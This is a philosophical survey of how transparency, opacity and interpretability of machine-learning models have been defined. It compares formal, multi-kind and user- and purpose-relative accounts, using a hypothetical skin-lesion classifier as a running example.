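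Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, proposed a mathematical definition. They complained that existing definitions don't help engineers to design interpretable models. Let *m* be the model, *h* the user's own way of reaching a conclusion, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to the user if, for every input *x*,

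τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)).

A model has inference equivariance if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, the model processes the input and someone translates its output. In the second, someone translates the input and the user draws the conclusion.

Suppose a simple model checks a lesion for asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven colour, and flags it if at least two of these signs are present. A user flags a lesion only if it is asymmetric and has an irregular border. The translation is trivial because the model and the user share the same terms.

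| Asymmetry | Irregular border | Uneven colour | Model | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | – | – |
| yes | no | no | – | – |
| no | yes | no | – | – |
| no | no | yes | – | – |
| yes | yes | no | flag | flag |
| yes | no | yes | flag | – |
| no | yes | yes | flag | – |
| yes | yes | yes | flag | flag |

The user's predictions match the model's output on six of the eight inputs. Barbiero and colleagues regard interpretability as a matter of degree and call a model partially interpretable if the equation holds for only some inputs, so this model is partially interpretable to this user. But the share of matching inputs can mislead, because the model flags four of the eight inputs and the user would predict only two of those flags. The two missed flags matter more to a patient than agreement about lesions with no signs.

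A second user also applies the two-of-three rule. This user agrees with the model on all eight inputs, so the model is fully interpretable to them. But if they know nothing about its mechanism, which could be a line of code or a network with millions of weights, the process is opaque to them by Humphreys's definition. Conversely, if the first user reads the line of code and understands every step, but still prefers their own rule for diagnosis, the process is transparent to them by Humphreys's definition but only partially interpretable, at least if *h* is the rule the user actually applies.

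In an appendix, Barbiero and colleagues partly anticipate the problem about mechanism. They distinguish semantic transparency, which concerns what the variables mean, from functional transparency, which concerns the form of the function and its parameters. For a model to be fully interpretable, users should be able to change a parameter and still predict the result. The second user might be able to predict what would happen if one sign were enough instead of two. But a network that has learned the two-of-three rule may not store the number two anywhere, and the user may be unable to predict the effect of changing one of its weights.

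### Checking the agreement with concepts

With three yes/no inputs, one can check all eight rows. With *D* yes/no inputs there are 2<sup>*D*</sup> rows, so a black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible versions. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

Researchers could instead test 1,000 photographs drawn at random from a clinic's patients and estimate the rate of agreement at that clinic to within about three percentage points. But Barbiero and colleagues want a guarantee for unseen inputs, which a sample can't give. For instance, a sample from a clinic that never marks lesions can't show whether the agreement holds for photographs with ink in them.

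They replace the pixels with a much smaller number of concepts. This works if, once one knows the concepts, nothing else about the image helps to predict the output. In symbols, I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) = 0, where *Y* is the output, *X* the image, *C* the concepts, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable helps to predict another. If the output depends on an image only through *K* yes/no concepts, one needs to check at most 2<sup>*K*</sup> rows. For three signs, that is at most eight rows, however many pixels the photograph has.

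The translation also has to be sound. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects. The objects are exactly those that all the sentences are true of, and the sentences are exactly those that are true of all the objects. A sound translation preserves this pairing. Translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound because both words apply to the same things. Translating it as "unum", which means "one", is unsound because "unum" applies to different things. Without this requirement, one could translate both "flag" and "no flag" as "examined", and the equation would hold for any user who described every photograph as examined.

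They then prove that one can check the agreement in fewer steps than the full table requires if and only if the translation is sound and a suitable smaller set of concepts exists. This is a gain, but much of the difficulty now lies in checking the translation. To show that something inside the network corresponds to "irregular border", one has to show that it responds to the same photographs that a dermatologist would describe that way, and there are as many possible photographs as before.

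Real classifiers may not satisfy the other requirement either. For example, the dermatological concepts that Rahman and colleagues tested left most of their melanoma classifiers' behaviour unexplained. An engineer can make a network base its output on named concepts, but Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that this loses information whenever the concepts are incomplete.

A translation can be wrong even when agreement is perfect, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut. Suppose the labels on a network's internal signals for "border" and "colour" are swapped. The two-of-three rule treats all signs alike, so the swap never changes the output. The user would predict every verdict correctly but be wrong about what the network had detected. Ruling this out requires comparing the signals with the lesions themselves.

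### Whether every function is interpretable

Barbiero and colleagues accept that "in principle, any function is interpretable", given a suitable translation and a suitable *h*. They compare the search for these to the way scientists form hypotheses about an unknown process. They add that not every user will find every interpretable function easy to understand.

How much it means to call a model interpretable under this definition depends on what *h* may be. If *h* can be any function, every model counts as interpretable, because the equation holds trivially when *h* is the model itself and nothing is translated. Requiring *h* to be the rule that a particular person now uses does separate models from one another, but the definition then measures whether the person and the model agree, and they may agree only because both are accurate.

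A middle option is to let *h* be any rule that the person could learn and apply. This seems closest to what people want from interpretability, but it depends on facts about human abilities that the equation doesn't contain. The definition is therefore a template in which the user and the translation must still be specified. Its fixed part is more informative than that of Humphreys's definition, because specifying the user and the translation gives a precise condition to test.

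According to *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), the machine-learning researcher Kevin Murphy claimed in a 2023 textbook that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. Barbiero and colleagues link this conclusion to the observation that interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reply that their own conditions can allow for these differences and remain universal, because the conditions refer explicitly to a user.

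The reply partly succeeds. As with "poisonous", a single definition can allow for differences between users, so those differences don't support Murphy's "never". But Murphy could accept this and deny only that anyone can apply a definition before the user is described. In 2025, Barbiero and colleagues themselves called their definition "not universal". To refute a more interesting version of Murphy's claim, they would need a definition whose fixed part gives the right result whenever someone fills in the blanks. The second user in the three-sign example is a reason to doubt that agreement alone can do this.

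### The 2026 versions and a causal alternative

By 2026 Barbiero and colleagues had reached a similar view, that a user's ability to predict a model's outputs is "essential (but not enough)", partly because it doesn't show that the user understands the model's internal behaviour. They keep inference equivariance as one of four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation. The model must also retain only the information its task requires, use concepts that have the same meaning in the model as they do for the user, and belong to a class of models that the user can reason about. They hypothesise that these four conditions are sufficient.

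The last condition replaces the user's single rule *h* with a set of possible mental models, at least one of which must match. In the paper's example, a model gives a high probability when exactly one of two inputs is present. A student who can think only in weighted sums has no matching mental model, but a researcher who can also handle sums with a bend in them does. Similarly, a user who can think only in rules of the form "all of these signs" can't represent the two-of-three rule, but anyone who can count signs can. The first user in the three-sign example can presumably count, so the same model could be partially interpretable to the same user under the 2025 definition and fully interpretable under the 2026 one.

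This resolves the ambiguity about *h*, but probably not the problem about mechanism. The listed properties, such as linearity, belong to the function from concepts to outputs. Two networks that compute the same function from the same concepts therefore get the same verdict, even if one counts the signs and the other looks up the answer in a table.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make the definition depend even more on the user. They derive the symmetries from premises about the needs of a particular "target entity", which may be an expert, a group of people or another AI. They call the theory a template, and compare changing its premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which yields a different but consistent geometry.

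They work out in detail the case of a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, which leads to three requirements. When the user thinks that a change to the input increases some quality, such as size, the model's measure of that quality must increase too. A change that affects none of the shared concepts must not affect the output. And the model may combine concepts only in ways that the user can follow. A lesion classifier whose score rises when someone draws on the skin violates the second requirement if ink isn't among the shared concepts. This improves on Humphreys's definition, which offered no obvious way to account for the effect of the ink.

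Experiments by Barbiero and colleagues suggest that the requirements are demanding. In Steerling-8B, a language model built around labelled concepts, predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of roughly 33,000 concepts. Barbiero and colleagues consider 500 still too many for a person to inspect, and if each were a yes/no input, the full table would have 2<sup>500</sup> rows. Restricting the model to 16 concepts made its predictions worse. Among small language models they trained from scratch, one that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of an ordinary model. Adding a channel for information outside the concepts closed most of the gap. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design, but with that channel switched off, their model predicted text about as badly as the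 concept-only model.

They say it is unclear whether their symmetries are exhaustive. They treat whether a model satisfies a given set of premises as a formal question that needs no user study. But which premises to adopt varies with users, tasks and domains, and they recommend studying users to assess such choices. For example, someone has to observe dermatologists to find out whether the premises describe them.

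Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) start from causes instead of symmetries. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they report that findings about models' internals often fail to generalise, and that researchers draw causal conclusions their evidence doesn't support. They want researchers to state such claims in explicitly causal terms and match them to the evidence. For example, showing that a signal inside a network predicts whether it will refuse a request doesn't show that the signal causes the refusal. The same applies to a sound translation, since a signal could match "irregular border" on every photograph while the network computed the score without using it.

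Joshi and colleagues also argue that what people can discover about a model depends on how they can interact with it. A magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, but a magnet can distinguish them. A network may likewise contain structure for which people have no words yet. The tumour biologist hopes to find a texture that dermatologists have never described, but a classifier that relied on such a texture would fail the requirement that outputs depend only on shared concepts. Barbiero and colleagues could add the texture to the biologist's vocabulary once somebody had described it, but the biologist wanted to use the classifier to discover it.

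## Views that divide transparency into several kinds

The dermatologist and the tumour biologist may both call the lesion classifier opaque, but one doesn't know about the ink and the other doesn't know what the texture has to do with tumours. "Transparency" may cover several properties, which would explain why no single definition suits both experts. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so jade has no single chemical formula, although each mineral has its own. Likewise, each kind of transparency might have a universal definition even if transparency as a whole has none.

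### Algorithm, code and run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, drawing on David Marr's levels for understanding information-processing systems. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

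Suppose a clinic's program sorts patients by risk. A nurse may know that it repeatedly swaps adjacent patients on the list who are in the wrong order, without knowing which lines of code do the swapping. A programmer who knows those lines may still not know that this morning's file listed one patient twice.

People can lack functional transparency even when they can read the whole program. In genetic programming, a computer assembles programs from small fragments, tests them on a task, then mutates the best ones and swaps parts between them. After many rounds, the best program may be so long and unintuitive that programmers can't tell what algorithm it follows, although they know how the computer produced it.

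Creel illustrates structural opacity with the Dark Energy Survey, a project in cosmology. Its scientists implemented the same model with two standard software packages and compared the results. The comparison uncovered coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. The cosmologists knew the algorithm but not how the packages carried it out.

One of Creel's examples of run opacity is a balloon-borne telescope. Cosmic rays can flip bits in its electronics and corrupt the data, and someone who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly might never suspect it. Another example is the risk score that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Such scores often rely on the number of earlier arrests, so racial bias in arrests carries over into the scores. Noticing this requires knowing where the data came from. The two problems have little in common except that neither shows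 up in the algorithm or the code. Run transparency may therefore be a name for whatever the other two kinds of transparency leave out, rather than a single property.

### Patched climate models

The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010) that analytic understanding of complex climate models is extremely difficult or even impossible. They used "analytic understanding" to mean knowing how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures. Climate modellers combine sub-models of the atmosphere, the oceans, ice and vegetation. When the combined model gives poor results, they may add a kludge, a piece of code that fixes the problem but has no principled justification. Later parts of the model come to depend on earlier kludges. The sub-models also affect one another throughout a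 run, so testing each one alone doesn't show how it will behave in the whole model.

Creel counts kludges as an obstacle to functional transparency, because the algorithm that scientists have in mind may no longer be the one that runs. But a single well-documented kludge is like the surname question on the clinic's scoring sheet. Anyone can see what it does, and the only problem is that nobody can justify it. Kludges seem to hide the algorithm only when there are many of them or when nobody has kept track of them.

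Creel also denies that analytic understanding would be enough. In Ray Fair's well-known model of elections, a strong economy outweighs almost everything else and keeps the incumbent party in power. One can trace the model's predictive success to that component and still not know why a strong economy has this effect.

O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, doubts that climate models are as hard to analyze as Lenhard and Winsberg suggest. A model at the National Center for Atmospheric Research produced surface temperatures that were too high when scientists gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the fault mainly to the parts that simulate clouds. Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that the clouds caused the error only in combination with the rest of the model, but O'Loughlin points out that this reply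 would work against any diagnosis. Patched climate models are therefore probably hard, but not impossible, to understand in this sense.

### Whether one form brings another

Creel holds that a person can have any of the three forms of transparency without the others, and most of her cases support this. The cosmologists knew their algorithm but not how the packages worked, and nobody can find a flipped bit by reading code.

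She also discusses LIME, a method that explains one decision of a classifier by fitting a simple model to its behaviour on similar inputs. A doctor might learn from it that sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue led to a diagnosis of flu. Creel calls this functional transparency about one decision and says it adds no structural transparency. But she grants that the classifier never builds such a list of symptoms. LIME's rule roughly matches the classifier's decisions on similar inputs but is not the algorithm the classifier follows, so LIME provides functional transparency only in a loose sense.

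Structural transparency without functional transparency is harder to imagine, because knowing how the code realises the algorithm presumably requires knowing which algorithm it is. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) applies Creel's terms to deep neural networks and infers that trained networks are opaque at the algorithmic level "and, thus," at the structural level. Creel argues instead that structural transparency is possible without functional transparency, because breaking a program into steps doesn't guarantee an understanding of the whole. But she regards such a breakdown as only partial structural transparency, and full structural transparency may well require the functional kind.

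This would not ruin the distinction. Every square is a rectangle, and both words have perfectly good definitions.

### How a network learns and what it has learned

The philosopher Florian Boge divides the opacity of deep networks in another way. How-opacity is about how a network changes in response to its training data, and what-opacity is about what it has learned. Greif restates this as the difference between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what it represents. Boge thinks the opacity of simulations is continuous with how-opacity, because it comes from the complexity of a computation, but that what-opacity is new. Scientists who write a simulation start from their own concepts of the target, whereas a network can pick out features of the data that nobody specified.

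Boge argues that the two are independent, citing research that reduced one while ignoring the other. One team tracked how much information each layer of a network carried about the inputs and the correct answers during training, and found that the networks went through two phases. The team could use artificial patterns of dots as data because it didn't matter what the network was learning. A team of physicists did the reverse with a network that had to distinguish signs of a hypothetical new particle from ordinary collisions. They removed the information about chosen quantities, such as the particle's mass, from the data. If the network could then only guess, it had been relying on those quantities. The physicists could find this out without studying the training process.

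Boge counts two aspects of opacity as independent if researchers can address them with separate sets of variables. Meeting this criterion is good evidence that research can reduce one without the other, but the two may still be closely related. For example, one can find a circle's circumference with string and its area by weighing a paper disc, yet either number determines the other. Similarly, a complete record of a network's training determines what the network learned. But no person could work that out from the record, so the distinction still matters to human researchers.

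Greif's wording raises a problem that Boge's largely avoids. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that generic deep networks don't meet the conditions for scientific representation, though networks whose architecture is based on theory may. If so, there may be nothing to know about what the lesion classifier represents, although it has certainly learned to respond to some features of photographs.

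### Opacity about the world

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, object that Creel's three forms all concern a system's inner workings and leave out things that matter to people outside computer science. Their own taxonomy has three main types:

- Access opacity is a lack of access to whatever one needs to explain, predict and control the system's behaviour. It can affect the training data, the training procedure or the learned model.
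- Semantic opacity is an inability to give a meaning to the information that a model stores or to the inferences by which it uses that information.
- Link opacity occurs when a model conveys too little about its target, such as the causes, mechanisms or laws behind a phenomenon.

Link opacity describes the tumour biologist's difficulty well. Facchini and Termine give a similar example of a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease. A decision tree, a flowchart of yes/no questions, may be as opaque to this biologist as a neural network, because neither describes the mechanism.

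But this stretches the usual meaning of "opaque". The rule "if the barometer is falling, expect rain" is very clear, yet it is link-opaque to anyone who wants to know what causes rain. Opacity normally means that something is there but hard to see, whereas the barometer rule contains no information about causes. Facchini and Termine could reply that scientists do call such models opaque, which may be true, but then the case for including link opacity rests on how scientists use the word.

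Facchini and Termine also criticise explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making AI systems understandable. They argue that most researchers in the field judge opacity by comparison with linear models, decision trees and rules, and treat these as transparent without saying what makes them so. They quote *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), which lists these three as the recognised interpretable models because people supposedly find them easy to understand. By contrast, according to Facchini and Termine, researchers who model human vision regard neural networks as more transparent than rule-based systems, because the networks also help to explain how something like a brain could do the processing.

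The complaint is fair to that survey but not to the whole field. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) does give reasons. A linear model adds up weighted features, so each weight can be read as the effect of one feature on the prediction. In a decision tree, one can follow the path that leads to the prediction. *Interpretable Machine Learning* adds that this stops working well with hundreds of features or very deep trees.

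Even a small linear model can mislead. Suppose a model of lesion risk adds points for dark pigment and subtracts points for diameter, and large lesions tend to be darker. Someone might wrongly conclude from the negative weight on diameter that large lesions are generally safer. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) warns against treating linear models as a "gold standard", partly because a spurious model can be as simple as a sound one.

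A more explicit standard is how much computation it takes to answer fixed questions about a model, such as whether certain features are enough to determine its output. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies this standard to ensembles, which combine several models. Reducing the number of decision trees in an ensemble makes it easier to interpret, but interpreting an ensemble of just two linear models is already intractable. By this standard, the models that the 2018 survey groups together differ considerably in how interpretable they are.

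### Which properties make a network opaque

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks what makes deep neural networks opaque. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights resulted from the training data. Søgaard considers five properties of deep networks that people have blamed for opacity: they have very many weights, calculate with continuous values, are nonlinear, use internal values with no defined meaning, and learn incrementally, from small batches of data in a particular order.

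The test is to add one of the properties to a simple model that everyone regards as transparent, such as a small decision tree, and see whether the result is opaque. Continuous values do not make it opaque, since a rule with thresholds for height and age is easy to understand. Neither does nonlinearity, which is familiar from income tax that starts above a threshold. Internal values without a direct meaning can be treated as shorthand, as mass can be for volume times density.

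Nobody could take in a decision tree with millions of branches, so Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity. Incremental learning is sufficient for training-opacity, unless the method reaches the same result whatever the order of the examples. Even in a network with only two weights, the weights' values may depend on the order of thousands of examples, and developers often don't record that order. If Søgaard is right, replacing the lesion classifier's continuous values with zeros and ones won't be enough to make it transparent.

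The test starts from models that Søgaard largely assumes are transparent, and Facchini and Termine object to this. Søgaard makes the assumption because people can work through small models by hand. But in Beisbart's example, the super-scientist Susan can check every step of a computation and still not understand it.

A model's opacity may depend on whether people have a short description from which they can work out what the model will do. Humphreys had already suggested something similar when he described some processes as their own simplest description. Opacity doesn't quite track size either. A model with a million equal weights is large, yet "count the features that are present" describes it completely. A network with a few dozen weights can apply the rules of the Game of Life, and after a thousand rounds nobody could say by inspection why a particular cell is alive. This second example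 counts against Søgaard's bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque.

### The schemes side by side

Each row of the table gives something a person might not know about the lesion classifier. The entries follow from the definitions, though some are debatable. A dash means that a scheme has no obvious place for the case.

| What the person doesn't know | Creel | Boge | Facchini and Termine | Søgaard |
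|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the weights resulted from the training images | run | how | access | training |
| That ink raises the score | functional | what | access | inference |
| What a signal inside the network stands for | structural | what | semantic | inference |
| That a memory fault changed one score | run | – | access | – |
| Whether a texture reflects how tumours grow | – | – | link | – |

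Greif sees a similarity between Boge's scheme and Facchini and Termine's, because both separate the workings of a model from its relation to the world. On this reading, how-opacity and access opacity concern the model's workings, and what-opacity and link opacity concern its relation to the world. Creel and Søgaard don't make this distinction, because all their categories concern the system itself. Even the two schemes that Greif compares match only loosely. Someone who discovers that the classifier relies on a certain texture has reduced its what-opacity but may still know nothing about tumours. Boge himself separates the features that a network finds in data from the mechanisms that produced the data.

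Readers also disagree about what a single scheme means. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) attributes to Boge an "opacity of representation" that concerns weights and activations, which places it inside the model, whereas Greif had placed it outside. Søgaard counts training-opacity as a form of functional opacity in Creel's sense, but Creel classifies one discovery about the influence of training data as a gain in run transparency. Google researchers had generated images of the features a network used to identify dumbbells and found that the images included arms, perhaps because every dumbbell in the training photographs had an arm holding it.

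Other lists divide the subject differently. Grünke's *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* (2022) includes joint work with Boge that separates opacity due to complexity, opacity due to the method, and model-opacity, which concerns what people learn from a model. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), which is about data protection and the justification of automated decisions, distinguishes opacity that comes from power structures, the method of processing, and the content of the information. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) has six types, because its aim is to identify which kinds regulators can remedy by disclosure. One of them, regulatory opacity, arises when lawmakers leave standards bodies to work out what a law requires. These lists differ at least partly because they serve different purposes, so the differences need not be mistakes.

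### What would make a list complete

A list of kinds of transparency can be complete without helping anyone decide what to investigate. For example, whatever someone fails to know concerns either the model or something else, so a list of those two kinds leaves nothing out.

Another way to list the kinds of transparency is to start from a theory of how a computer program can be described. Creel adapted Marr's levels, and Facchini and Termine describe both the training procedure and the learned model at five levels, from the functions they compute down to their physical execution on hardware. Such a list might cover every way of describing the program, but it would still leave out the tumour biologist's question.

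One could also call a list complete if every difficulty that people report fits one of its categories. The list could then become incomplete if people report a new kind of difficulty. Facchini and Termine call their taxonomy partial.

None of the lists of opacities comes with a rule for what would count as a new kind of opacity. Even an unfinished list can be based on a good definition that provides such a rule. Chemists continue to add elements to the periodic table, but they know in advance what would count as a new one because an element's number of protons determines its place.

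In a footnote, Creel encourages users of her taxonomy to add categories within its three types when this helps describe a particular system. For example, they might separate the transparency of the learning algorithm from that of the algorithm it learns. Creel concedes little here to the view that practice fixes the definition, because adding categories within a type doesn't change how the type is defined.

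Creel concedes more when she accepts that other people could divide the subject differently. She then has to defend her own division by its usefulness. It explains why methods such as LIME help, and it lets people choose which form of transparency to aim for. Those are reasons for adopting an explication in Carnap's sense, and they depend on what scientists are trying to do. So Creel can define each form for every program without studying scientific practice, but she needs facts about practice to show that these are the forms worth distinguishing.

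Creel's definitions also don't determine which form of transparency a particular person needs. She observes that a step-by-step account of a diagnostic system would be useless to doctors but could help the people who maintain the system find faults.

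## Definitions that leave a place for the user and the purpose

Doctors and maintenance staff may need different things from the same diagnostic system, and a schema such as "transparent to user A for purpose P" can allow for this. Philosophers can work out the schema's form by reflection, but somebody has to study the users to fill in A and P.

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, developed this idea for machine learning by proposing to ask to whom a system is interpretable, not only whether it is. They define transparency as how much information a system provides about its workings and training data, and interpretability as how much of that information a person can take in and use. Epistemic transparency is therefore closer to their interpretability than to their transparency.

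Tomsett and colleagues list six roles that people can have in relation to an AI system. Creators build or own the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs. Executors make decisions based on the outputs, and decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect. Data-subjects are people whose personal data helped to train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. One person can have several roles. In a medical example, they debated whether the executor was the doctor, who is responsible for the treatment advice, or the patient, who makes the final choice.

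The list includes people who are easy to forget, such as someone whose photograph is in the lesion classifier's training set. That person may want the group to delete the photograph, and may first want to know what that would change. Deletion would immediately change a method that compares each new photograph directly with the stored ones, but a neural network would stay the same until the developers retrained it.

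### From a person's role to what they must know

*Solving the Black Box Problem* uses these roles to fill the gap that Humphreys left when he didn't say which elements are relevant. For Zednik, an element is epistemically relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. Physical parts, mathematical states and even reasons can all qualify, and different agents need different ones. To find out which, one starts with the person's role, works out what question someone in that role asks, and looks up what kind of answer the question calls for. The questions come from Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science:

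- *What* is the system doing? The answer describes which outputs it gives for which inputs.
- *Why* does it do that? The answer identifies a regularity in the world that the system's behaviour tracks.
- *How* does it do it? The answer describes the intermediate states and steps between input and output.
- *Where* does it happen? The answer identifies the hardware that carries out those steps.

What-questions and why-questions belong to Marr's computational level, how-questions to the algorithmic level, and where-questions to the level of implementation.

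Zednik's main example is a network that estimates the risk of a loan. A bank clerk has to know how to enter the data, such as a date of birth with the year first. The loan officer has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. A lawyer who checks for discrimination has to know whether the network has linked foreign birthplaces with risk. A developer who wants to change the network's behaviour has to know what categories it has learned, which might include "foolhardy".

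Why-questions are unusual because one answers them by "looking out" at the world rather than inside the system. Zednik illustrates this with a well-known and probably invented story about a network trained to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones. The photographs of friendly tanks were all taken in sunshine and those of enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Someone could list every photograph it labelled "enemy" without knowing that it was responding to the weather.

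### The four users of the lesion classifier

Applied to the lesion classifier, the framework gives roughly these results:

| Person | Role | Question | Level | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | creator | how, sometimes where | algorithmic, implementation | which features the network detects on the way to a score, and what each one does |
| Dermatologist | operator and executor | what and why | computational | what a score means, and which features of lesions or photographs it tracks |
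| Patient | decision-subject, perhaps executor | why | computational | which features of the mole or the photograph led to the high score |
| Tumour biologist | none that fits well | why | computational | what the texture corresponds to in tumours or in clinics' photographs |

Zednik's framework handles the ink better than Humphreys's definition. The dermatologist needs to know that the score tracks ink, and perhaps that surgeons tend to mark the lesions they already suspect. Both facts qualify because Zednik lets features of the environment count as relevant elements, even if this stretches the word "element".

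The patient is harder to classify. Zednik expects decision-subjects to ask why, but this patient also wants to know whether the same mole would have got the same score on lighter skin. By Zednik's definitions that is a what-question, because the answer is the model's output for another input. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) similarly criticizes role-based frameworks as too coarse and too static. For example, they may assume that only creators need details about individual cases, when auditors could want them too. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed machine learning practitioners in industry and found that interpretability depended on their role, but also that colleagues negotiated it as a project went on.

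Zednik acknowledges that people in the same role can differ in background, training and preferences, but leaves those differences aside. A defender of his account could give up the link between roles and questions and ask the patient what they want to know. The four questions would still show what kind of answer to look for.

The framework gives the tumour biologist about half of what they need. An answer to the why-question would show whether the texture comes from the lesions or from the way clinics photograph them, much as it would show whether a classifier was detecting tanks or weather. But the answer Zednik has in mind is a regularity. If the texture appeared in every fast-growing melanoma and nowhere else, that would answer the why-question without showing what makes those melanomas grow.

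The framework also helps in choosing a method. A heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, can answer a why-question if a person recognises what it highlights. A dermatologist, for example, would recognise a highlighted purple line as ink. Zednik grants that heatmaps help less when a network has picked up something people cannot easily recognise or name, which may be the biologist's situation.

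How-questions require other tools. In a 2018 study that Zednik discusses, Bau and colleagues examined a network that generates pictures of churches. They found units that corresponded to trees, and switching those units off removed trees from the pictures. A developer might similarly look for units that respond to ink and switch them off.

Sometimes the information is spread over too many units for this. Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that process sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. They trained a second network to read intermediate results from the first one's internal activity. After reaching the 3, a network that finishes the inner bracket first should hold −1, while one that keeps a running total should hold 6. The readings fitted the running total better. Zednik points out that this shows how a network works without giving the developer an obvious way to change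 it.

### Adding the purpose

A dermatologist may use the lesion classifier to decide which patients to see first or whether to cut out a mole. The role is the same, but the dermatologist needs to know more for the second decision. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) therefore defines transparency as always being of something (X), for an audience (A) and for a purpose (P). It exists when relevant and understandable information about X is available and accessible to A, so that A has sufficient information for P.

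Each condition can fail separately. If nobody has tested the effect of ink, the information isn't available. If the developer has tested it but refuses to share the result, or buries it in a footnote, the information isn't properly accessible. A table of weights is accessible but not understandable to a patient. An account of how the network was trained may be understandable but irrelevant to the patient's question.

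Hayes and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who wants to know the reason for a decision so they can contest it. The applicant needs information that supports a challenge, but doesn't need a full account of the credit-scoring model. X can be a model, an organisation or a procedure, such as how a clinic acts on high scores.

On one account, transparency is a state of affairs and openness is an attitude. A leak can therefore make an organisation more transparent even though its leaders wanted to keep everything secret.

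Their formula also requires that experts could come to know the thing in question, whatever the audience. Without this requirement, a clinic might claim to have made the classifier transparent to patients by telling them a simple story that satisfied them but that no expert could confirm.

### Understanding that is true enough

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also makes the standard depend on the user, but for a different reason. Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true. Páez argues that people generally cannot meet this requirement for deep neural networks, because they cannot trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths inside it. He proposes that researchers aim instead for understanding, which is possible even with some falsehood. For example, a subway map that distorts the distances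 between stations makes the network easier for passengers to understand, as long as its lines, stations and intersections are correct.

For an opaque classifier, the equivalent of the map is a simpler model that approximates it. Páez judges such a model by how well it fits the original, how clearly its users learn where it is inaccurate, and whether the intended users can understand it. The fit only has to be "true enough" for the purpose, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. He also complains that researchers had ignored how much time users have to study the simpler model. But he rejects a purely subjective standard, so it would not be enough for a model to feel clear to its users.

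Suppose a one-page rule reproduces the lesion classifier's classifications on 95% of a clinic's photographs but doesn't mention ink. The rule may be true enough for a clinic that never marks lesions, but dangerously misleading for one that does. There may also be no good rule of this kind. Rahman and colleagues could explain so little of real melanoma classifiers' behaviour in a dermatologist's terms that a one-page rule written in those terms might match the classifier's output poorly.

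Páez probably goes too far in giving up on true explanations. If researchers digitally remove the ink from a photograph, change nothing else, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, then the ink was a reason for the high score. That explanation is true, though incomplete. Páez holds that such tinkering supports only weak generalisations unless one also understands something of the model as a whole. This is a fair warning about new cases, but a dermatologist may only be asking about the score for this photograph.

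### When mistakes cost more

Specifying the user and the question may not settle how much transparency is enough. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that this also depends on how much harm an error would do. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and many philosophers hold that people should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

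Sullivan compares a 2017 melanoma classifier with a 2018 network that used roughly the same method to classify people as gay or heterosexual from photographs of their faces. Doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with melanoma, but the supposed connection between facial structure and sexual orientation was controversial. The network's creators offered their results as support for a theory of where sexual orientation comes from. People have used similar ideas about faces to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people still suffer discrimination throughout the world.

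Sullivan concludes that the network for sexual orientation has to meet a higher standard. Researchers need more independent evidence that the patterns it found hold in the world, and more assurance that the patterns they extract from the network are the ones it uses. This mattered because heatmaps showed that the network put a lot of weight on makeup and hairstyle, although its creators were mainly interested in face shape. High stakes can oblige researchers to use a more reliable method of explanation even if it needs more computing power.

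Sullivan treats the consequences of error as separate from the purpose, because the standard can rise while the target and the researcher's interests stay the same. A tumour biologist may ask the same question about the same texture whether the answer will guide the next experiment or persuade clinics to stop doing some biopsies.

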